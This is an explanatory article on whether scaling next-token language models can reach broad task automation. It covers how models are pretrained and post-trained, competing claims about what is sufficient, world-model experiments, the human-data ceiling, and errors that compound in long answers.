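# Whether scaling next-token language models can reach broad task automation, or other training objectives are needed

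## Background: how language models are trained and what broad automation means

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It writes by choosing one piece, adding it to the passage and computing again. Modern language models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, and the models get most of their knowledge from learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, code and other writing.

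Researchers disagree about how much training on that task can achieve. Larger models trained on more text have kept improving, and some researchers expect that training on the same task with more data and computing power will produce systems that can do most human work. Others hold that a system must also practise reaching goals, learn from the results of its own actions, or train among other agents that are learning too. People often confuse these views because developers already combine several kinds of training in one model and because "doing most human work" can mean several things.

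### Next-token prediction

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in the open family described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens.

Greene (2026) describes the training procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model starts with random weights. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, using only the tokens before that position. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments store in the weights whatever regularities help with prediction, including grammar, facts, and what a line of code will do. Nobody has to label the text, because the text already contains the correct next token.

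The quantity that training lowers is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The x's are the tokens of the text, T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the true token xₜ given all the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, and the amount it adds becomes large as that probability approaches 0.

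The following calculation uses invented probabilities for the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon". Each word counts as one token, and the model has already read "The".

| True next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| leaves | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| at | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| noon | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| Average | | 2.70 |

The loss is 2.70. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 15, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. Suppose a timetable appeared earlier in the text, and a better model uses it to give "noon" a probability of 0.40. Its loss is 2.13 and its perplexity is 8.4. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over K2-Horizon's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4.

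Greene takes the logarithms to base 2, so the sum is also the number of bits needed to store the text without loss, using the model as the code. The ferry sentence takes 15.6 bits with the weaker model. Training a better predictor is the same as training a better compressor, which is why arguments about what prediction can achieve use both terms.

A low loss shows only that a model predicts text well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that log-perplexity does not measure success at tasks, though it closely tracks the performance that people perceive in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the number depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer cuts the same page into more tokens, the total loss is divided by a larger T. Ettinger, Bertsch and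 colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, avoid this tokenizer problem in some of their tests by dividing by the number of bytes in the text.

### The stages of training

K2-Horizon is a useful example because its developers documented every stage of training. The largest model has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them to process each token. The K2 Team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature in several languages. This stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. In the next stage, known as mid-training, the team kept the same objective but used 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The amount of text the model could process at once grew from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

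A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It treats a request as more text to continue. After "List three causes of the First World War", it may write the list or the next question on an exam paper, since the web contains both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) stated in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their work at OpenAI set the pattern for post-training, which is all the training that comes after pretraining.

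Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, collected written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model to reproduce each complete answer token by token. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the examples differ. This stage can now be far larger. The K2 Team used 330 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning for their biggest model, partly to teach it the formats of unfamiliar agent software.

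Judging an answer is easier than writing a good one for the model to copy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives this as the reason for the next method, since people can readily judge many aims that they would struggle to write down as an exact formula. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had their contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. They used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then had the language model answer 31,000 more prompts, scored each answer with the reward model, and changed the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model acts, receives a score and shifts towards what scored well. Here the score estimates human approval of a whole answer.

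Raters preferred the tuned 175-billion-weight model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This fell to 71% when the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, so prompting alone closed part of the gap. These results measure raters' preferences on prompts typical of OpenAI's customers in 2022, and do not show that the tuned model could do anything GPT-3 could not.

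A reward model can misjudge an output, but for some tasks a program can check the answer instead. *Tulu 3 (2024)* named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A function checks the model's output for a given prompt and returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a key, or run tests on code. The K2 Team used this method to train five specialist copies of their largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining unanswerable requests. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five copies' weights into one model.

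The signal from a verifier is sparse, since a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single number, whereas pretraining would have corrected it at every token. But the number measures success, and RL averages it over text the model produced itself, including its mistakes, while pretraining averages its loss over text other people wrote. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that in post-training, fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. Developers combine these methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that models with a great deal of verifiable-reward training still receive large amounts of training on human feedback.

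How developers divide training between pretraining and post-training is less settled. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training for their 32-billion-weight model, Olmo 3, at a cost of roughly $2.75 million. They later continued the RL for another 21 days on fewer chips, using about 12% as much chip time as the main pretraining run. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, writes that most training compute now goes into RL environments. Neither Olmo 3 nor K2-Horizon fits this, but both come from research institutes, and the largest companies may divide their compute differently.

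Neither of these two training records lists self-play, a kind of RL, as a separate stage. In self-play, a system's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself, so they improve as it does. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the laboratory DeepMind, which was scored on wins and losses. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, it beat the chess program Stockfish without training on any examples of chess games.

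### What broad task automation means

Broad task automation means AI doing most economically valuable tasks about as well as skilled people, at a cost that makes it worth using. People often mistake AI that meets only some of these conditions for broad automation.

High benchmark scores alone do not amount to broad automation. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and it covers tasks that are easy to score. Olmo 3.1 Think answers 96% of the problems correctly on MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics, but that score doesn't show whether it could do an accountant's work for a week. A model can also rank first and still fail more often than an employer would accept from someone doing routine work. K2-Horizon's largest model came first among five comparable open models on a test of using software tools, with a score of 65%.

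The definition also requires more than automating single tasks within a job. A program that drafts a lawyer's letters still leaves the lawyer to deal with the client, set the strategy and judge whether each letter should be sent. Measuring how much of a job remains is hard because official task lists are coarse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that even the most detailed descriptions of AI engineers' work in O*NET, a database of tasks across the whole US economy, are so general that they cover nearly everything these engineers do. The group proposes a much finer list for AI research, which could be used to track the share of tasks automated over time. Automating every task on that list would still cover only one occupation. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will affect the economy mainly through wide deployment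 across ordinary work, contrary to the popular view that it will do so mainly by speeding up research.

Superhuman ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for broad automation. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person but automates almost no paid work. A system could meet the definition while being no better than a competent professional at anything, if it were competent at enough things and cheap enough to use.

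Broad task automation includes physical work such as cooking, nursing and laying pipes. These tasks are economically valuable, and a definition that left them out would make the question easier. Most of the evidence about language models, however, comes from work done at a computer, so it supports conclusions only about that part of the economy. Physical work and computer work may also be automated at different times. Vedder reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose pretraining included first-person video and recordings of people operating robots remotely, can control robots on basic tasks without further training. Vedder also argues that robotics has no source of data comparable to the internet for the first stage of training, and that imitation will not make robots reliable unless RL follows it.

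### Four claims

Most positions in the debate come down to one of four claims.

The *pretraining-only claim* is that scaled pretraining, with prompting and light tuning, is enough for broad task automation. Light tuning means getting a base model to take requests and answer in a usable form, on the scale of Ouyang and colleagues' 13,000 demonstrations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, comes close to this position in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he writes that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. One can accept this account of where ability originates and still think those methods are indispensable. The pretraining-only claim would be false if base models kept getting better at prediction but still could not do some large class of work that similar models with heavy RL could do.

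The *two-stage claim* is that pretraining followed by large-scale RL on set tasks, which developers choose in advance and know how to score, is enough for broad automation. K2-Horizon and Olmo 3 were trained this way, as were the leading commercial models, in outline. The claim's weak point is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks. Nobody can write a checker for every job, and Transformer observes that models still struggle in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right. The two-stage claim would fail if the gains from RL stayed close to the trained tasks and developers could not write scoreable tasks for most of the economy.

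The *experience claim* is that systems must learn mainly from the results of their own actions, not from human text. David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research until 2026, is the clearest example of someone acting on this claim. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 to build systems that learn from experience and play without imitating human data, but it has no product yet. The disagreement is about the word "mainly", because a two-stage model also learns from its own actions during RL. However, its information about the world still comes mostly from human text, and its weights usually stay fixed once people start using it. If a system of this kind could do most jobs well, that would refute the experience claim.

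The *competition claim* is that systems must train among other goal-seeking agents that adapt to them. On this view, adapting rivals generate an autocurriculum, a sequence of ever harder challenges that nobody has to design. K2-Horizon's simulated users meet this requirement only if they adapt to what the system does. The claim would be false if a system reached broad task automation without any such agents in its training.

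The pretraining-only and two-stage claims are about what is enough for broad automation, while the experience and competition claims are about what is necessary. A two-stage system that did most jobs would refute both claims of necessity. It would not refute the pretraining-only claim, since the RL might have helped without being necessary. If two-stage systems stalled, that would not show whether they lacked experience, competition, or something that none of the four claims mentions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that scaling existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, and put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

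### Two distinctions

The claim that next-token prediction is enough for broad automation can mean that it is enough with unlimited data and compute, or enough at an affordable cost. Suppose that a skill matters for only one token in a million, and that mastering it would raise the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9. By the loss formula, the average loss would fall by only about 0.000002. A large enough model would eventually learn the skill with unlimited training. On a real budget it may never do so, because millions of other corrections reduce the loss more, even though an employer might value the skill highly. Arguments that prediction must in principle lead to general ability are usually about the unlimited case, while forecasts that extend a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data and compute grow, are about models that someone might build.

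Affordability also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. At that rate, a task that costs 1,000 dollars to run today would cost about 77 dollars in a year and 6 dollars the year after, so a method that is too expensive now may soon be affordable. However, running a model is only one of the costs, and a lower price does not create missing training data.

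The other distinction is between changing the training objective and changing the architecture, data or surrounding software. An architecture is the design of the network, and nearly all current language models use one called the transformer. The K2 Team altered part of that design in one of their models, which scored within a few points of another of their models while using a seventh as many active weights. Both learned by predicting the next token. If a new architecture trained that way automated most work, that would support the pretraining-only claim, even if the architecture bore little resemblance to today's systems. The same applies to changes in the surrounding software, called the harness, which gives a model tools, files and repeated attempts.

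Critics of language models often object to several of these things at once. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. His alternative changes both the architecture and the objective. It predicts abstract summaries of what comes next instead of raw tokens, and it adds a second system that learns by acting. If such a design succeeded, that alone would not show which change was responsible.

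Data is the hardest of these to separate from the objective. Supervised fine-tuning looks like a new kind of training but uses the same loss as pretraining. A 2026 base model may also benefit indirectly from RL, even if it was never trained with RL itself. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus are synthetic (generated by software), and its mid-training included records of agents at work. When a model learns to predict text from another model that RL has improved, its objective is still pure next-token prediction, but some of the skill in that text came from trial and error. A strong base model trained on such text is therefore weaker evidence for the pretraining-only claim than an equally strong one trained only on human writing.

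## The argument that predicting text well enough is enough

Anyone who holds the pretraining-only claim needs a reason to think that a system trained to predict text would end up able to do people's jobs. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Text records the products of most human work.
2. To predict text better, a model must represent whatever produced the text.
3. The last small reductions in loss carry the most valuable skills.
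4. Prompting or light tuning can turn a good predictor into a worker.

This argument combines points made mainly by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Some of its premises are true only for a predictor that has reached the lowest possible loss.

### Where the argument comes from

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, describes what a language model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the model has learned which words go together, the loss is below 3, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. Branwen puts human performance on the same task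 at about 0.7 bits.

Branwen concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the last small reductions in a model's prediction error require the most understanding. The errors that remain near the end of training are rare and add little to the average loss. If a model guesses "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name, its loss is less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that always gets it right. Describing someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds far less than that. But readers notice both mistakes immediately, and avoiding the second takes some grasp of what is happening in the story.

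Branwen also wrote that this reasoning had never seemed convincing before GPT-3. To Branwen, it resembled proofs that some algorithm can solve every problem if it runs on a computer larger than the universe. The necessary text might not exist, or a model might use all its capacity on surface details. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token.

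Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a shorter version of this argument when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in March 2023. He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that led someone to write it, including the writer's thoughts, feelings and ideas. When Patel asked whether such a model could ever surpass people, Sutskever replied that one could ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from the people it has learned about, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". But in the same interview he thought it quite likely that general AI would take a different form in the end, probably a combination of older ideas. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the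 years from 2026 as a new age of research.

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write a list in which each line gives the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only has to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writes down results after observing them, while a model predicting the paper's text has to predict the results before seeing them. Training to predict text can therefore reward more skill than the people who wrote it had.

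Yudkowsky went further and wrote that predicting text is harder than being a human. Commenters objected that this compares perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another, and that by this standard chess is also harder than being a human. Others defended a weaker reading, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That reading is correct, but a model may stop improving even when much better predictions would still be rewarded. Yudkowsky himself thought it obvious that GPT models would not learn to factor large numbers.

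### Text as a record of work

Much office work produces text, such as contracts, reports, code, diagnoses and lesson plans. Branwen compares people to cyanobacteria, the microbes that filled the early atmosphere with oxygen, because people constantly produce text that depends on logic, causality and history.

Text records results much better than it records the work behind them. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts, and a plumber's invoice gives the price of a repair but doesn't describe how the joint felt when it was tight enough. Yudkowsky notes that people spend hours or days on some of the text that a model must predict in a single pass. To do as well as the writer, the model has to find a shortcut to the result or learn the missing steps from somewhere else.

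More computing power does not fix this, since even a perfect predictor of text would learn only what leaves some trace in text. Different data might help by capturing steps that finished documents leave out, such as the records of agents at work that the K2 Team added and the first-person video that OpenAI added. The premise is therefore fairly safe for the products of computer work, weaker for the process of doing it, and weakest for physical work.

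### Whether prediction requires a model of the source

The mathematics supports the second premise in the limit. The average loss on text can be split into two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a predictor with the true probabilities. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce D but not H. When D reaches zero, the model's predictions are exactly those of someone who knew the process that generated the text. The formula doesn't determine how a model with a small but nonzero D works inside. It might contain a rough copy of the process, or a very long list of correlations that usually give the same answer.

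In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internals of a small transformer trained to predict moves in Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C5 or D6, with no rules and no picture of the board. On new games, the move it rated most probable was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

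They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The best probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. On average, the new predictions differed from the legal moves for that board by 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

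So a network trained only to predict Othello moves had built a representation of the board and used it to choose its predictions. Later work strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that the same network represents the board in a simpler, linear form, which the first team's linear probes had failed to find. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found representations of the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

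Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a very different result with the streets of Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each route as a sequence of compass directions. They then trained three transformers to predict the next direction, each on a different kind of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, or random walks. All three models did very well by the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from the network more than 90% of the time. For new pairs of start and end points, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest.

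The researchers then tested whether the models' predictions were consistent with any single map. When two routes to the same destination pass through the same intersection, the same directions should be possible from there, but the models often allowed different ones. The researchers also replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns, as if a road were closed, and counted how many trips still reached their destination by a valid route.

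| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Score for treating two routes to the same place alike (1 is perfect) | Valid trips with no detours | Valid trips with a random detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The team drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the team added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

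Vafa and colleagues also proved that a model recovers the rules of such a world completely if and only if it is exactly right about which next tokens are possible. Being nearly right guarantees very little, which they illustrate with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random almost always makes a legal move, yet it has no information about the position. The second premise is therefore guaranteed only when prediction is perfect. Otherwise, researchers have to test case by case whether a model represents the source of its data.

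The training data explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Vafa and colleagues tested the original Othello networks. The one trained on random games passed. The other, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 games between championship players, did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Similarly, the Manhattan model trained on random walks handled detours far better than the models trained on efficient routes. Random data includes the strange situations that expose a faulty model of the world. These situations are mostly missing from purposeful data, which includes most human writing. The web's size and variety partly compensate for this, but a model trained on competent work will have seen few examples of recovering from a mistake that no competent person would make.

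The same experiments also show that a model can be useful without being coherent. The random-walk model reached its destination on nearly every trip, even though its implied map was wrong. GPT-4, the strongest language model Vafa and colleagues tested, solved all of their simple seating puzzles but failed most of their consistency checks. An employer who only needs a model to handle usual cases might not notice the flaw, but broad task automation also includes plenty of work that people pay for because the case is unusual.

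### Whether the last reductions in loss matter most

The third premise links prediction to useful skill. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured that link in 31 public models. They used almost only base models, because fine-tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. To avoid text the models had already seen, they collected recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, with at least about 100 million characters of each. They compared each model's average score on 12 benchmarks with its loss on this text, measured in bits per character to remove the effect of different tokenizers.

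| Area | Correlation between bits per character and benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | −0.935 |
| Coding | −0.937 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −0.953 |
| All three together | −0.931 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. For the general-purpose models, a straight line predicted the average score to within about 3 percentage points. The models came from different companies and had different designs, sizes and training data, so the result is not limited to one model family.

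This is good evidence that loss tracks ability, but weaker evidence that the last reductions in loss matter most. A straight line means that equal reductions in loss brought equal gains in score. If the last reductions reflected the deepest skills, the line should have become steeper as loss fell, at least on benchmarks that measured those skills. The benchmarks also consisted of short questions, with inputs of no more than about 2,000 tokens, and jobs involve more than answering such questions. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the higher scores.

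In the same data, general-purpose models scored roughly 0.55 to 0.65 bits per character on web text, already below the 0.7 that Branwen gave for people. Yet these models, which included Meta's Llama 2, could not do most office jobs. This is also a difficulty for Branwen's argument, since he had asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted text as well as a person. The comparison is loose, because web pages contain a lot of repeated and formulaic text and the human figure comes from different material. Still, it suggests that a model can match people's average score by recalling names, phrases and formats far better than they do, while remaining worse at reasoning.

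Such a result is possible because the loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token report states the result of a difficult calculation. A model that learns the calculation might raise the probability of that token from 0.1 to 0.9, which lowers the average loss by 0.0022. Another model could get the same reduction without learning the calculation by raising the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by about 0.2%, for instance from 0.5 to 0.5011.

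In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a response to the enthusiasm over GPT-3, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that most of the abilities people mean by general AI might depend on the last small reduction in loss before it reaches the entropy of text. That reduction could be so small that measuring it would take far larger test sets than anyone uses. Scaling laws could then hold perfectly while those abilities remained out of reach. The enthusiasts' main reply was that GPT-3 was plainly more capable than GPT-2, so a feasible increase in scale had already produced something valuable. That comparison is evidence about only one increase in scale, and each later increase needs separate evidence.

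Not all of the remaining loss reflects missing skills. Some of it comes from Yudkowsky's unfactorable numbers, and some from words that people make up on the spot. Predicting those words would take extraordinary ability but have no value to an employer. A model that predicted text as well as possible would have every skill that affects the probability of any text. A less capable predictor may never learn a valuable skill that barely lowers the loss, and next-token training fails to teach some tasks at all.

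### The human-data ceiling

The fourth premise is that once a model has the ability, prompting or light tuning can get the model to use it. GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples was the first strong evidence for this. In 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge raised the main objection, which applies even to a perfect predictor.

Pretraining brings a model's output closer to the distribution of text on the internet. People wrote that text, and none of it shows superhuman work, so a perfect model of it would write what people write, including their mistakes. Millidge's example is a base model prompted with "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Even if the model had worked out the solution, writing it down would be a wrong prediction, because no web page contains it. The likely continuation is that the problem is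 hard and nobody has solved it.

More elaborate prompts run into the same problem. If a prompt claims to come from a textbook published in 2050, the model has to estimate where such text would appear on today's internet, which is in discussions of prompting or on unusual forums. A prompt can still make unlikely text more probable, but it has to supply the information needed to do so. If a correct new answer has a probability of one in a trillion, the prompt must contribute about 40 bits pointing towards it, which in a hard case may be nearly as much information as the answer itself contains. After light tuning on thousands of questions and answers, the model instead predicts what the person who answered them would write, but that person's knowledge is also limited.

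On this view, learning to predict text makes a model's output more truthful at first, but not indefinitely. A weak model improves at both prediction and truth by learning that Paris is in France, while a very strong one keeps predicting better by learning exactly which false things people believe and when they say them. Millidge accepts that a model might find new knowledge by combining what many people wrote, and regards the question as open. Much depends on the data, since a model trained on records of superhuman work would not be limited to human ability. Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) again describes pretrained models as approximations of their data, and adds that RL changes this.

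Sutskever tries to get round this objection by imagining a person of great wisdom, but Millidge would reply that the model predicts how the internet portrays wise people. The objection matters less for broad task automation, because the definition requires only work about as good as a skilled person's. A model that could reproduce the work of a skilled accountant, lawyer and programmer on request would meet that standard in those jobs without surpassing any of them. The ceiling is a serious problem for automation only if the model reproduces average writers when the job needs good ones, or if the skilled people never wrote down what they did.

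### How a copy can outplay its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that models trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on games from the chess site Lichess, written out as text. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and two others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The training text included moves and results but no ratings, and the models were not given the rules or the board position. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

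The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable options. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts, and as the temperature approaches 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

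A hypothetical position shows why lowering the temperature helps. If weak players find the best move 40% of the time and choose each of six bad moves 10% of the time, a model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. It finds the best move 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, and 100% near 0. Because the players make different mistakes, choosing the model's most probable move works like taking a vote among them.

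Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, lowering the temperature is necessary. If a perfect copy learns from k players who each contribute equally to the data in every position, then at a temperature of 1 its expected score R is their average:

R(copy) = (1/k) · Σ R(playerᵢ) ≤ best R(playerᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, so Millidge's ceiling provably holds for a model that samples faithfully. However, changing a single setting is enough to let the model exceed that ceiling without further training.

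The chess models' improvement over the players they were trained on was limited. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make more similar choices, which leaves less random error to remove, and their measurements of common positions agreed with this. The gains came mostly from a small number of positions where weak players tend to blunder. Even at low temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 lost more often than it won against the easiest setting of Stockfish. Sampling at low temperature acts like a majority vote, so it makes play worse when people share a mistake. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a model near temperature 0 makes it every time. The researchers describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say that it gives no evidence that such a model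 could find solutions beyond a human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways past the ceiling. They generated text from simulated experts writing about fictional people and places, so they could control what each expert knew. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, a model trained on all their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly through the same voting effect.

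Another of their tests is closer to how a language model might automate many jobs. The experts in this test shared misconceptions outside their own fields, so voting would not have worked, but they wrote more about what they knew. With enough experts, a model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Because lawyers write more about law than other people do, and cryptographers more about cryptography, a real model can learn each subject mostly from its experts and so know more than any one of them.

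Combining knowledge was harder. Some questions needed facts from two different experts, and no single expert could answer them. A model with a billion weights got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a method using simple shortcuts. Rewording the training text raised the score only to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step before answering, it scored above 60%. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

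## Where next-token training fails to find the solution

Critics often say that a system trained to predict one token at a time cannot plan. This complaint combines two objections, which *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues should be kept apart. The first is that small mistakes may accumulate during generation until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. The second is that on some tasks a model may never learn the right prediction in training, even from a very large number of correct examples. Software that checks a model's work and makes it try again can deal with occasional mistakes, but it helps much less if the model is only guessing.

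### Errors that pile up in long answers

In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, gave the best-known argument about errors in generated text. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 200-token answer has about a 13% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Brown University (2026) reports that in spring 2026 he still regarded large language models as essentially a dead end.

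The algebra is right, so the dispute is about whether it describes real systems. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. The last assumption fails when a model can notice and correct its mistakes. A reply in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model reasoning in writing can revise a wrong answer and finish with the right one, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer.

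Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with one that allows recovery. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has a 1% chance of taking a correct answer off track, and that an answer already off track has a 10% chance of getting back at each token. The probability of being on track then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer becomes. Recovery is easiest when a program can find the mistake, as with code or formal proofs. LeCun's formula fits better when a step cannot be undone, as when a payment is sent to the wrong account.

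Even without recovery, an improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can let a model do tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws this more hopeful conclusion from the formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

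Sinha and colleagues then measured how errors build up in practice. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, supplied one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Models also made mistakes more often as a run went on. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models, including larger ones, made more mistakes later.

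The researchers think this happens because next-token training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Versions of Qwen3 trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. RL may not be the only reason, because these models also worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning, and removing old turns helped the other models too.

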